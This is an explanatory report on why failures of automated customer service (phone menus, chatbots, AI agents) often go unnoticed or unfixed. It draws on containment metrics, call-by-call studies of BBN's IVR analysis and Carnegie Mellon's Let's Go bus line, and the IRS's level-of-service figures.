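# How deploying almost-reliable automation shapes which failures get noticed and fixed

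## Automated service and how a failure reaches the people who could fix it

Automated customer service uses machines instead of staff to answer people's questions and carry out their requests. Banks, airlines, phone companies, tax offices and benefits agencies all use it. The operator is the organisation that runs such a system and could have it fixed, and the user is the person who has to deal with the system to get something done. Most of these systems work most of the time. A failure is a contact that ends without the user getting a correct answer or a finished task, whether or not anyone notices. The user often bears the lost time, lost money or other harm, but the operator has the power to fix the system, so whether it gets fixed depends largely on whether the operator finds out.

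A phone menu, or interactive voice response (IVR) system, plays recorded options and takes key presses or spoken words. It then reads out an answer, such as an account balance, or puts the call in a queue for staff. Callers usually know when it has failed them because the option they need isn't there, or the system gets their words wrong and starts again.

A chatbot answers typed questions in sentences. Simpler ones match each question to a topic on a fixed list and return a scripted answer. Newer ones use a language model to compose the reply, so a wrong reply can read as well as a right one. In the United States, about 98 million people, or 37% of the population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The ten largest commercial banks all had one.

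An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as the operator's billing or booking system, with little or no human direction between steps. For example, an agent can change a customer's delivery address, where a chatbot may only explain how to do it. Agents came late to customer service. Gartner (2025), a business research firm, surveyed 265 heads of customer service in April and May 2025. It found that AI agents were rising in value but were not yet among the ten technologies that respondents ranked highest.

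### Why operators deploy systems that still fail

The most obvious reason to automate customer service is cost. Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) put the median cost of a contact at $1.84 for self-service and $13.50 for channels with staff. Machines also answer immediately and at any hour. The CFPB lists this among the likely reasons banks adopted chatbots, along with savings of about $0.70 per interaction. Public bodies also automate to give staff more time for harder questions. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the US tax agency, gave this reason when it recommended automated phone tools for routine questions, and the agency agreed.

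An automated system doesn't have to be reliable to save the operator money. Suppose that every user tries self-service first and that a share *q* of them never goes on to staff. At Gartner's medians, the average user then costs the operator $1.84 + (1 − *q*) × $13.50. That is less than the $13.50 cost of going straight to staff as soon as *q* exceeds 1.84/13.50, or about 14%. This share includes users who gave up, and on the day of the call each of them saves the operator as much as a user who got what they wanted.

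The cost gap may shrink. Gartner (2026) forecast in January that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case, more than many offshore staff, as data centres become more expensive and AI vendors stop subsidising their prices. Gartner (2026) also surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that 87% think a company that uses generative AI for service must offer a way to reach a person.

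### What the contact measures count

Operators most often quote the containment rate, which is the share of contacts that end inside the automated system without reaching a member of staff. Deflection means steering users to a website, menu or bot with requests that staff would otherwise have handled, so counting deflections requires guessing what those users would have done. A user abandons a contact by leaving before getting an answer or reaching a person. The resolution rate is the share of contacts that solved the user's problem, as judged by the user in a survey, the operator from its logs, or the vendor that sold the system.

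In a hypothetical example, two operators each receive 1,000 contacts and transfer 300 to staff, so both report a containment rate of 70%. At the first, 680 of the 700 users who weren't transferred got what they needed and 20 hung up. At the second, 200 got what they needed, 350 gave up, and 150 left satisfied with a wrong answer. The machine resolved 68% of contacts at the first operator and 20% at the second. The containment rate gives only an upper limit on the share of contacts the machine resolved, which could be as low as zero.

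Repeat calls inflate the containment rate further. If a user hangs up in frustration twice and reaches a person on the third call, the first two calls count as contained because they never reached a person. The containment rate for those three calls is 67%, even though the automated system solved nothing.

People in the industry know about this problem. Marie Angselius Schönbeck argues in *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* that containment made sense for phone menus, which were meant to keep simple calls away from staff, but is a poor measure for systems that can resolve an issue from start to finish. She suggests counting how many contained callers call again about the same issue within 48 or 72 hours. This count would be useful and easy to collect, but it would miss the 150 users in the example who believed a wrong answer and everyone who gave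 up for good.

Operators do not agree on what counts as containment. Angselius Schönbeck treats a caller who hangs up as contained. *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a guest post on Call Centre Helper by the software vendor CallMiner, counts both abandonment and transfer as failures. Two operators with identical traffic could therefore publish very different containment rates. Manning's *Planning for improvement*, a textbook chapter on running chatbots, uses finer categories. It counts automated resolutions and planned handoffs to staff as successes, counts abandonment and unplanned escalation as failures, and keeps a separate class for users who disconnect or ask for a person straight away. This is a clear improvement, but the operator still decides what is logged as an "automated resolution", and the user may disagree.

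### From a failure to a fix

When a server crashes, an alarm alerts an engineer, who investigates. Wrong answers and unhelpful menus don't trigger alarms, so reports of them have to pass through a chain of people to reach someone who can fix them.

Someone must first notice the failure, and a customer given a wrong answer about a fee may not notice until the bill arrives. Someone must then report it, by complaining, correcting the machine or telling a member of staff. The operator must record the report where the people who maintain the system will see it; a clerk who apologises, refunds the fee and closes the case may leave no record of the bot's mistake. An analyst must trace the failure to a cause, perhaps an outdated help page or a menu branch that leads nowhere. Finally, a manager must judge the cause worth fixing. The Manning chapter describes how teams rank issues for this purpose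 by how often they occur, what return a fix would bring and how much work it needs.

A break anywhere in the chain leaves the failure in place. When the break comes at either of the first two links and no alarm goes off, the result is an unreported failure, one about which the operator receives nothing at all. The number of reports that reach an operator is a simple product:

reports = contacts × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of noticed failures reported

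This product can change when a system improves. In an invented example, an operator replaces version A of its chatbot with a much better version B.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of failures that users notice | 90% | 50% |
| Share of noticed failures that users report | 30% | 10% |
| Reports | 5,400 | 200 |
| Reports per 100 failures | 27 | 5 |

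From version A to version B, failures fall 5-fold but reports fall 27-fold, because the share of failures that people notice also falls 1.8-fold and the share of noticed failures that they report falls 3-fold. An operator who learned from version A that 27 reports mean 100 failures will estimate about 740 failures from version B's 200 reports, when there were 4,000. Version B is better, but the operator will think its failure rate is 0.74% when it is 4%.

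The later links also weaken. If each version's failures have 40 equally common causes, version A yields 135 reports per cause and version B yields five. A cause that draws five complaints in 100,000 contacts will not rank high on a list that managers sort by frequency, although it still affects 100 people.

The result depends on the assumption that noticing and reporting both fall. If they had stayed at version A's levels, version B would have drawn 1,080 reports and the operator's estimate would have been exactly right. There are reasons to expect both to fall. The failures that survive an upgrade may be the ones that look like successes, and people tend to check a machine less when it is nearly always right. Users may also blame a rare failure on their own mistake. And when engineers work from reports, they fix the failures that people report, so the ones that remain are those nobody reported.

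The operator can also overestimate the number of failures. Suppose users notice 90% of version B's failures and report 60% of those. The operator then gets 2,160 reports and infers 8,000 failures, twice the true number. The operator's estimate is too low whenever the share of all failures that users report drops below the old 27%, and too high whenever it rises above that. A rise is plausible where the upgrade removes petty annoyances but leaves failures that cost people money, or where users have come to expect flawless service and are indignant when they don't get it. A fall in complaints after an upgrade is therefore weak evidence about the size of the improvement. To estimate it better, the operator has to check a random sample of all contacts, including those that drew no complaint.

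### When a fix pays

Suppose the news does arrive. The operator still has to want the fix, and on a narrow financial view it will want it only when

contacts × failure rate × cost per failure × operator's share of that cost > price of the fix

The error cost is the cost of each failure, whoever bears it. The operator's share is the part the operator bears through repeat calls to staff, refunds, lost customers or legal claims. An hour that a user spends stuck in an automated menu counts toward the error cost but doesn't appear in the operator's accounts.

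In an example with invented prices, each of the two chatbots handles its 100,000 contacts in a year, a failure costs $30 on average, the operator bears 10% of that, and a fix that would end the failures costs $50,000. Version A's failures cost the operator 100,000 × 0.20 × $30 × 0.10 = $60,000 a year, so the fix pays for itself within the year. Version B's failures cost the operator $12,000, so the fix does not, although they cost $120,000 in total, of which users bear $108,000. The operator would have to bear about 42% of the cost of version B's failures for the fix to pay for itself within the year.

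Over five years, version B's failures cost the operator $60,000, which is enough to make the fix worthwhile. But an operator can act only on the failure rate it believes. If it counts reports and arrives at 740 failures, it will estimate its yearly loss at about $2,200, and the fix will appear to take more than twenty years to pay back. Underreporting and the operator's small share of the cost both make the fix less attractive.

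For some kinds of contact, the operator's share may even be negative. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a service department whose front line has little authority to pay, so a customer who wants more must take the trouble to escalate. Its main result is that this arrangement can raise the firm's profit, because the hassle screens out smaller claims as well as illegitimate ones. According to *Why Is Customer Service So Bad?*, USC's plain-language account of the research, a third of complaining customers have to call at least twice, and some give up after the first call, which saves the company the refund. The front line in the model consists of people, and the model doesn't show how many firms use this arrangement. Still, a bot that can't grant refunds fits the description well. When a user with a valid claim gives up on such a bot, the operator gains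 from the failure, so under the inequality it has no reason to fix anything.

### Leaving and complaining

Dissatisfied customers can make an operator bear more of the cost of a failure by leaving or by complaining. The economist Albert Hirschman gave this standard account in a 1970 book, calling the first response exit and the second voice. Exit takes away revenue, while voice takes up staff time but also carries information. Hirschman (1974), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, looked back on the book and compared the rich detail of a complaint with the "blankness of silent exit". A company that loses a customer learns at most that something is wrong. But complaining takes time and effort, and leaving an ordinary supplier usually takes little of either, so customers have more reason to skip the more informative response.

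Even when customers exit, a supplier may not learn that anything is wrong. Hirschman observed that if customers circulate among several equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and sees no sign of discontent. This could happen in markets such as American banking, where every large competitor runs a chatbot.

Hirschman also expected customers to go elsewhere when food gets duller but to complain when it becomes a health hazard, because the public interest is at stake and some people then find complaining worthwhile in itself. This suggests that dangerous or scandalous failures in automated service will become known sooner than tedious ones, even where the tedious ones do more harm in total.

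Hirschman left open whether people complain more or less when they have few alternatives. They have less chance to leave, but their complaints also carry less weight if the firm knows they are unlikely to leave. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models this question. In the model, a customer who suffers a drop in quality can go to the trouble of complaining and may get a concession, then decides whether to stay or leave. If the two sides meet only once, the firm has no reason to concede anything and the customer has no reason to complain. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, the firm may make a concession to keep the customer, and it is more willing to do so where weak competition makes each customer more profitable.

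The three economists then tested the idea on several million tweets to or about seven large US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. Tweets increased on days when an airline's punctuality in a market got worse, and the increase was larger where that airline dominated the airport. Airlines were also more likely to answer customers from the markets they dominated. This is good evidence that people speak up when service gets worse. But everybody on a late plane knows that it is late, and the government publishes the delay, so the study doesn't show how people respond to failures that are easy to miss, such as a chatbot's confident wrong answer.

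Some users can neither leave nor usefully complain. A taxpayer cannot switch to another tax office, and a person claiming a state benefit cannot choose another agency. If they can complain only through the phone menu that failed them, the complaint may be counted as another contained call. The operator's side of the inequality then includes no lost revenue, and the reporting chain breaks at its second link. The failures continue to harm users while the operator's figures look fine. They come to light only if an auditor, a court, a journalist or a legislator with angry constituents exposes them, or if the operator looks for them itself. Gans and colleagues cite theoretical work by Fornell and Wernerfelt in which a firm that has trouble observing its own failures will want to make complaining easier. That result applies to a firm that could lose customers, so an operator whose users cannot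 leave needs another motive to find its failures.

### "So-so" automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace workers without doing the work much better. They worry that these machines displace staff but raise productivity too little to create demand for workers elsewhere, whereas the usual worry about automation is that it works too well. MIT Sloan's account of the idea gives two examples, automated phone customer service and self-checkout tills. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu says that nobody likes it when an airline puts them through automated menus, and that firms only "reduce their costs a little bit" by installing such systems. Bloomberg's *How 'Meh' AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) uses the same example to warn about AI.

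The remark about airlines rests on common experience rather than data, but it can be compared with some cost figures. Gartner (2019) found that only 9% of customers solved their issue completely through self-service, when a self-service contact cost about $0.10 and a contact with staff $8.01. If the other 91% all went on to staff, the average user cost $7.39, a so-so saving of about 8%. At Gartner's 2024 median costs, the same 9% resolution rate would leave the operator slightly worse off than having no self-service. Real savings may well be larger, but that would mean some users without a full solution also never contacted staff, and some of those will have given up.

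Robohub similarly notes that self-checkout shifts work to customers, who do it unpaid. A caller who listens to nine options and then starts again is also doing unpaid work. An operator's cost per contact includes none of that labour.

Customer service AI can also suggest replies to human workers instead of answering customers directly. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied such an assistant with 5,172 support workers and found that they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Because workers read each suggestion before the customer does, they have a chance to catch a mistake before it does harm and tell a colleague about it. They may still miss some mistakes. Newer and less skilled workers became faster and better with the assistant, but the most experienced became slightly faster and slightly worse.

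## Two phone systems whose calls were checked one by one

Around 2002, a team at the research company BBN went through calls to commercial call centres one by one, whether or not anyone had complained, to work out what each caller wanted and whether they got it. Speech researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did the same for a bus information line they ran in Pittsburgh from 2005.

### Why a hang-up looked like a success

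Suhm and Peterson (2002), in *A Data-Driven Methodology for Evaluating and Optimizing Call Center IVRs*, presented the BBN team's method for evaluating phone menus, which the team's patents describe at length. *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit* (Peterson and Suhm, 2005) explains that the usual reports on phone menus gave only "peg counts", the number of times callers reached a given prompt or menu, without linking those visits to particular calls. A peg count of 3,000 for one menu in a day might mean that 3,000 callers each heard it once, or that 1,000 callers each played it three times because they couldn't follow the options.

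The reports also marked every call that ended inside the menu as "resolved", whether or not the caller got any useful information. The share of "resolved" calls was therefore the containment rate under a better-sounding name. Menu software records that a caller has hung up, but not whether the caller was satisfied.

### Following a call from start to finish

The BBN team recorded whole calls, including any conversation with staff after the menu. It could do this with equipment at the call centre, by dialling into the centre's monitoring port, or by routing incoming calls through a recording site. Three programs then reconstructed each caller's path. One detected the tones from key presses, another recognised certain prompts by comparing them with samples, and the third worked out which route through the menu fitted both. The operator didn't have to alter its phone system, a job the inventors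 considered error-prone and disruptive.

People listened to the rest. They noted why the caller had actually rung, what information was exchanged and whether the problem was solved. A caller might go through the same menu several times, give up, and then ask an employee for something the menu already offered. The conversation makes it fairly clear that the menu's wording was at fault, but neither a peg count nor a log of key presses would explain the call.

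The team then sorted calls by whether the caller had served themselves in the menu, gone on to staff, or abandoned the call without getting anything useful. The old reports had counted self-served calls together with those abandoned in the menu. Peterson, Suhm and colleagues describe a cheaper version in *System and method for assessing a call center* for operators who couldn't afford to process thousands of recordings. An analyst listens to calls and fills in a coding sheet for each one, and a few hundred calls could be enough.

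This method still has limits. If a caller hangs up in the menu, the recording shows where they left but usually not why, because they never told anyone what they wanted. The team also treated a task as done once the call reached a certain point, such as the reading out of a balance, so a caller who heard an accurate balance but had rung about something else could count as a success. Peterson and Suhm suggested asking a small sample of the callers served by the machine why they had called.

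They also proposed an alarm based on corrections by staff. When a member of staff transfers a caller to another department, or enters a different customer number from the one the menu collected, that is evidence that the menu made a mistake. An operator could track how often this happens, without asking staff to file reports, and alert its engineers when performance falls below a set level.

### Automation measured in staff time

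The patent's main purpose was to put a value on a phone menu. Peterson and Suhm defined its benefit as the staff time it saves compared with sending every caller straight to a person. They divided the menu's work into tasks, such as taking an account number, routing the call and giving out information, and estimated how many seconds of staff time each completed task saves. They then grouped calls into profiles according to which tasks the menu had completed:

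benefit per call = Σᵢ fᵢ × (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × Bⱼ)

Here *fᵢ* is the share of calls with profile *i*, *Aᵢⱼ* is 1 if the menu completed task *j* in those calls and 0 if it didn't, and *Bⱼ* is the number of seconds that task *j* saves. A caller who enters an account number (15 seconds), hears useful information (40 seconds) and then speaks to staff has saved 55 seconds. A misrouted call counts against the menu, because the first member of staff spends time finding out that the caller belongs elsewhere.

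The patent's example covers 3,636 calls. The menu fully handled 2% of them, and in 18.7% the caller gave up without getting useful information. If all the callers who gave up hung up inside the menu, a conventional report would have counted their calls as resolved too, giving a total of 20.7%, about ten times the true figure. The menu captured an account number in 41.5% of calls but delivered information in 3.1%. Misrouting wasted 2.8 seconds per call, and the net benefit was 13.4 seconds per call.

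Peterson and Suhm describe the call centre in this example as hypothetical, so its figures are not evidence of how often phone menus failed in 2002. The odd total of 3,636 looks like it came from a real data set with the client's name removed, but nothing in the patent confirms this. In another example, a redesign raises the benefit from 17 to 26 seconds per call. At 15 million calls a year and 52 cents per minute of staff time, the extra 9 seconds are worth about $1.17 million a year. Peterson and Suhm do call one example a case study, of a large telecommunications company with 10 million calls a year. They projected that a better touch-tone menu would save $1.2 million and that adding speech recognition would save a further $1 million.

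Staff time saved is a much better measure than containment, because a caller who hangs up having achieved nothing adds nothing to the benefit, even though that caller took up no staff time. Measuring staff time also gave managers a reason to pay for a fix, in a unit they already budgeted for. But like the cost per contact, it leaves out the caller's own time. If a redesign only let the 18.7% who abandoned their calls reach a person, it would add little or nothing to the score while raising the operator's wage bill.

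At least one operator did no analysis of this kind. In *Goldilocks and the Three IVRs* (Polkosky, 2009), a psychologist who advised on phone systems recalls asking an organisation for data on how callers used its menu. It had none, and nobody there had heard of such an analysis. A small group decided which prompts to change by reading satisfaction surveys and complaints, so its decisions depended entirely on callers who had chosen to give feedback.

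### Pressing zero

Callers had found ways around the menus. Peterson and Suhm mention people who pretended to be calling from an old rotary-dial phone, which can't send key tones. The Seattle Times' *How to outsmart automated phone systems* (2005) recommended the trick. The most common shortcut was to press zero. Paul English, a co-founder of the travel site Kayak, collected these shortcuts in an online "cheat sheet". Udell (2016) recalls in *Customer service and human dignity* that the entry for American Express was "0 repeatedly". English told NPR (2005) that the list had drawn more than a million hits in a few months. *Like a Circle in a Spiral* (Bailor, 2006) reports that this response led him to start the website GetHuman in February 2006.

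Some people want a person however good the menu is, so a million hits doesn't measure how often the menus failed. Still, a caller who presses zero is far more useful to the company running the menu than one who hangs up, because the log can show where in the menu it happened and the caller then tells a member of staff what they wanted. English hoped that companies would see the list and think, "I had no idea we made it that difficult."

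Some companies did make it easier to reach a person. Macy's told The Seattle Times that within a month its first menu would explain how to do so. Until then, callers had to press zero repeatedly and ignore a voice saying it couldn't understand them. In Speech Technology's *Is Paul English Right*, the head of the call-centre supplier Genesys noted that Citibank advertised that its customers could press zero for a human. He argued that getting out of a menu should be easy, but thought a company might reasonably make callers supply some information first. Angel.com, another supplier, responded to Paul English with a cheat sheet advising businesses not to hide the option of speaking to staff.

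Other companies closed the shortcuts. English said in WGBH's *Hate customer service calls GetHuman will do them for you* (2016) that when he published a company's secret number, the company would change it, and sometimes an employee would send him the new one. The Seattle Times tried shortcuts at about 60 organisations and found that pressing zero made some systems hang up. Callers who pressed zero often swamped a main desk whose staff couldn't answer their questions, which gave companies a practical reason to disable it. Still, the two consultants the newspaper interviewed urged their clients to keep zero working.

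Nobody seems to have counted how many phone system operators added a way out of the automated menu and how many removed one. It can also be hard to tell whether a change was deliberate or a mistake. In Consumerist's *WaMu Disables Zero To Operator* (2006), a customer of the bank Washington Mutual reported that zero had stopped working that morning and that pressing it repeatedly ended the call. A member of staff said this was an error and promised to pass it on. Zero worked again less than an hour after the customer first noticed the problem. The bank may have acted unusually quickly on the staff member's report, or someone there may have read the complaint online.

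Closing a shortcut can make an operator's figures look better. Suppose 300 of 1,000 callers press zero and reach staff, so containment is 70%. The operator then disables zero, and 200 of the 300 reach staff another way while 100 hang up. Containment rises to 80%, although the menu has served nobody better. A working shortcut can also hide failures. A caller who presses zero during the greeting never tries the menu, so the operator can't tell whether it would have failed them. The shortcut also lets the most determined callers leave the menu, and they may be the most likely to complain.

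The Seattle Times reported that employees secretly wrote to English with back-door numbers for their own companies. They evidently knew that callers were struggling to get through. Sending the numbers to English, an outsider with a website, helped callers who found his list but did not change the phone menus.

### The Pittsburgh bus line

Let's Go, the Carnegie Mellon system, answered calls to Pittsburgh's public transport authority when no staff were on duty, from 7 p.m. to 6 a.m. on weekdays and 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. at weekends. Before March 2005, callers at those hours heard a recording telling them to ring back during business hours. With Let's Go, they could say where they were leaving from, where they were going and when. The system checked that it had recognised their answers correctly, looked up the timetable and read out the details of a bus. Raux, Bohus and colleagues report in *Doing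 Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System* that it took about 20,000 calls in its first year.

Containment rate couldn't show how often calls succeeded, because the line had no staff to take a transfer and the rate would have been 100% every night. Instead, the researchers' software marked a call as complete if the system had gathered enough information to give a result or to say that it didn't cover the route. The researchers then listened to recordings of some of the calls and judged whether each caller had been given the right information. Of the complete calls, 79% were successes. Incomplete calls counted as failures, since the caller had learned nothing. In early 2006 about 55% of calls were complete, so if the 79% still held, about 44% of all calls succeeded. Treating the 55% as the success rate would have overstated it by about a quarter.

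These percentages leave out calls of fewer than six turns, which the researchers thought might not be genuine attempts. That was reasonable, but getting a bus time took at least six turns, so every omitted call ended without one. Some of those callers presumably wanted a bus time but lost patience.

Listening to the calls also revealed why some failed. The team transcribed the calls from March 2005 and found an average word error rate of 64%. This is the number of words that the speech recogniser got wrong, missed or added, as a percentage of the words spoken. The success rate fell steadily as the error rate rose. The researchers then checked 102 calls for problems with turn-taking, and 85% had at least one. In about half of them, background noise or a murmur from the caller made the system break off in mid-sentence. About 10% of the calls failed mainly because of turn-taking, which was a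 fifth of all the failures. Callers might have complained that the line was useless, but they would probably not have identified turn-taking as the cause.

This work led directly to one fix. When the system couldn't understand a caller, it often began its reply with "Sorry, I didn't catch that" and then gave advice. Callers frequently started talking straight after the apology and missed the advice. The researchers removed the apology, shortened the prompts and added more specific suggestions, such as speaking louder or moving somewhere quieter. They labelled calls from three days before the change and three days after it. After the change, the system recovered from 24.1% of these breakdowns, up from 19.8%. The share of complete calls rose from 49.7% to 55.2%, though this increase could be due to chance.

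### Test callers and real callers

Developers usually test a phone system on recruited volunteers before putting it into service. Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, surveyed 15 earlier studies and found that most had students or colleagues talk to the system in a quiet lab. They then recruited 39 students to call Let's Go in the same way and compared 102 of those calls with 200 from the public. By the automatic measure, the students completed 80.7% of their calls and the public 67%, even though one of the students' three tasks required a change of buses, which the system wasn't built to handle.

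The students also talked more and kept going for longer, while the public interrupted, asked for help and used the keypad more often. Students in a lab get paid even if they fail to find a bus, whereas a real caller may be standing on a noisy street, worried about missing the last one.

The Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010 tested whether this gap would change the ranking of competing systems. Four teams each built a version of the bus line. Black, Burger and colleagues report in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* that speech researchers from around the world first tried all four, following eight scenarios on a web page. Most of these testers didn't know Pittsburgh. System 2, which a graduate student had built as a class project, had connection problems and poor results, so the organisers dropped it. In July and August 2010 they put the other three into service, switching systems every two days until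 each had run for 14 days.

The researchers labelled the result of every call by hand. They counted a call as a success if the system gave a correct bus time, or correctly said there was no bus on that route or at that hour. They were fairly lenient, accepting a stop within 15 minutes' walk or a time within an hour of the one requested. The table leaves out calls in which the caller never spoke. The middle columns of the live results are derived from the researchers' counts.

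| | Success, controlled test | Success, live | Wrong answer, live | No answer, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 21.2% | 18.5% |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 21.4% | 14.0% |
| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 17.0% | 11.0% |

System 3 was clearly the best in the controlled test, but System 4 did better with the public. System 3's failure rate more than tripled, from about 11% in the test to 35% in public use. The other two systems also did slightly worse with the public, but those differences are within the margin of error. A developer who chose a system on its test results could easily have chosen the wrong one, though one reversal among three systems is too little evidence to tell how often test results are misleading.

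Black and colleagues traced much of the difference to speech recognition. Systems 3 and 4 had almost the same word error rate in the controlled test, about 28%. With the public, it rose to 42.5% for System 3 and 35.7% for System 4. System 4 always asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably made the answers easier to recognise. The speech researchers who tested the systems may have needed this guidance less.

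The wrong answers matter more for this report than the ranking. In all three live systems, more than half of the failures ended with the caller hearing something false. Many of these callers heard that there was no bus, or that the system didn't cover it. Such answers were wrong 53% to 63% of the time. In the controlled test, Systems 3 and 4 hadn't made this mistake, but they had given only about 19 such answers between them. A rider who wrongly hears that there is no bus may walk home or pay for a taxi and never learn that the answer was wrong. Under the automatic measure from the first year, the call would have counted as complete.

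Even careful labelling left some calls in doubt. The researchers counted a call as a failure if the caller hung up without an answer, though some callers may have hung up because their bus had arrived. They also asked whether a plain "no" should count as a success when there is a suitable bus two blocks away. The labellers decided what counted as success without asking the callers.

### Who paid to find out

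Carnegie Mellon learned how often its phone line failed because it ran the line for research. Raux and colleagues wrote that research on speech systems needed large numbers of real users, and the US National Science Foundation funded the work through a grant to improve speech interfaces for the public. The university didn't need the line to save on wages. A failed call still wasted the rider's time or made them miss a bus, but it gave the researchers data and something to publish. For the 2010 challenge, the researchers had every call transcribed by hand and released the recordings, transcripts and success labels to other researchers, but they didn't say which team had built which system.

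Labour was the main expense in checking calls. Raux and colleagues limited their turn-taking study to 102 calls because someone had to listen to each one in full. But an operator needs far fewer calls to estimate its overall failure rate than to identify the full set of causes. The live results for System 3 came from 430 calls, enough to estimate its success rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. A bank or a phone company could afford to have someone listen to 430 calls, but it would have less reason than a university to measure the rate and much less reason to publish it.

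Knowing the failure rate didn't eliminate the failures. In 2006 the Carnegie Mellon team retrained its speech recogniser on the transcribed calls and got only a marginal improvement. By the 2010 challenge, the line had handled more than 130,000 calls and entrants could train their systems on years of recordings, but the best system still failed 28% of the people who spoke to it.

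## The US tax agency's phone lines and chatbot

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, received almost 104 million calls in the year to September 2025. Its staff answered about 30 million of them, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. Many callers are worried about a debt, a frozen refund or a letter they don't understand. Because callers can't go to another agency, the IRS has to learn about bad service from its own figures and the official watchdogs who check them.

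The "level of service" was the best-known of those figures for more than two decades. Johnson and Holtzblatt note in *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?* that IRS commissioners often cited it in testimony to Congress.

### What "level of service" counts

Many people take the level of service to be the share of calls that the IRS answers. It is closer to the share of callers waiting for a member of staff who got one. In slightly simplified form, the formula is:

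level of service = (calls answered by staff + information messages) / (calls answered by staff + information messages + calls lost while waiting)

The lost calls are mainly those where the caller gave up in the queue, got a busy signal or was cut off. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress 2023* (2024) lists three kinds of call that the calculation leaves out: calls where the caller hangs up before joining a queue, calls that the phone menu sends to an automated answer, and calls to lines outside the department that runs the main helplines. Almost a quarter of callers in 2023 used those outside lines.

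How the formula treats automated answers is less clear than this list suggests, because it counts "information messages" as if staff had answered the call. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has also written that the level of service for early 2024 included callers who wanted a person and got an automated response. Whether or not automated answers are counted, one that fails to help the caller can't lower the figure.

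In an invented example, 1,000 people call. Of these, 250 hang up in the menu, 340 go to recorded answers, and 410 join a queue, where 350 reach staff and 60 give up. If the recordings don't count, the level of service is 350/410, or 85%, although only 35% of callers spoke to anyone. If every recording counts as an information message, the level of service is 690/750, or 92%. If a more tedious menu made the 60 hang up before they joined the queue, the level of service would rise to 100%, even though staff answered no more calls.

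The 35% isn't a success rate either. Some of the 340 callers who heard a recording will have learned what they wanted to know, such as the status of a refund, and some of the 350 who reached staff will have got a wrong answer.

### The wider figures

The table compares the level of service on the main helplines with the share of all calls that staff answered. The filing season, when most people send in their tax returns, runs from January to mid-April. The 31% comes from Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, and the other figures come from the Taxpayer Advocate.

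| Period | Level of service, main lines | Share of all calls answered by staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 filing season | 85% | 35% |
| Year to September 2023 | 52% | 29% |
| 2024 filing season | 88% | 31% |
| Year to September 2025 | 60% | 29% |

According to The Hill's *IRS phone service is falling behind*, the IRS reported a 75% level of service to Congress in October 2023, at the end of the year in which staff answered 29% of calls. It is unclear what the 75% covers, but it is probably a shorter period or a different set of calls, because the National Taxpayer Advocate gives the full-year level of service as 52% on the main lines and 51% on all lines.

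The 52% is a safer basis for comparison. On the same main lines in the same year, staff answered 17.9 million of 71.6 million calls, or 25%. Leaving out the other lines therefore made almost no difference to the full-year figure. Nearly all of the gap came from how the agency counted callers who hung up in the menu or got an automated answer.

Leaving out the other lines mattered much more during the filing season. *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times Do Not Fully Reflect* (2025), a report by the IRS's auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, compares the lines. For the 2024 filing season, the IRS reported a level of service of 88% and an average wait of three minutes, but both figures covered only 33 main lines. Another 27 lines, for matters such as debts, audits and suspected identity theft, handled about a third of all the calls that staff answered,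 and their callers waited 17 to 19 minutes on average. Across all 60 lines, the level of service was 63% and the average wait was eight minutes. That implies a level of service of roughly 40% on the 27 lines the IRS left out.

Service on the main lines also got worse after the filing season ended. By June 2024, their level of service had fallen to 48% and their average wait had risen to 13 minutes. This average understates how long some people waited, as do Social Security's wait-time figures. The IRS counts each transfer as a new call, so a person who waits ten minutes in each of three queues is counted as three ten-minute waits. In the year to September 2024, staff transferred about a third of calls without resolving them.

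Some of the worst service was on lines that people had little choice but to call. When the IRS suspects that a thief has filed a return in someone's name, it freezes the refund, and the taxpayer may have to phone to release it. The level of service on that line was 17% in the 2024 filing season, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. National Taxpayers Union's *Grading the IRS* puts it at 29% in the 2025 season, and at 46% for the line serving people who owe money. The reported level of service on the main lines in 2025 was 87%.

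The IRS's call-management centre tracked the wider figures throughout the year, and the agency's head of taxpayer services pointed out that they appear in its annual Data Book, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS should be more transparent when communicating phone service metrics, report says*. TIGTA recommended that the agency publicise these figures as widely as the 88%. The IRS refused, arguing that waiting times for more than a hundred lines would confuse the public and that the level of service "does not provide information to determine taxpayer experience when calling". The second point is a fair criticism of the measure, but the commissioner had cited the same measure to the Senate in April 2024 as a sign that the agency was exceeding its goals.

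### What the target cost

The Treasury secretary had set the IRS a phone service target of 85% for the 2023 filing season. IRS staff who answer phones also process letters and amended returns, but they can't easily switch between the two during the day, so the agency had to keep people at the phones in quiet times to answer calls quickly at busy ones. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, staff on the main lines spent 1.27 million hours that season waiting for calls, or 34% of their time there.

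The agency also moved 572 employees to the phones from the unit that helps identity theft victims. Those victims waited about 19 months on average for the IRS to settle their cases and pay their refunds, and about 484,000 cases were open at the end of the year. The Advocate blamed the delays largely on the priority given to phone calls. Most of the victims had low or modest incomes, and many taxpayers depend on their refunds for living expenses. The victims' wait affected the level of service only if they phoned.

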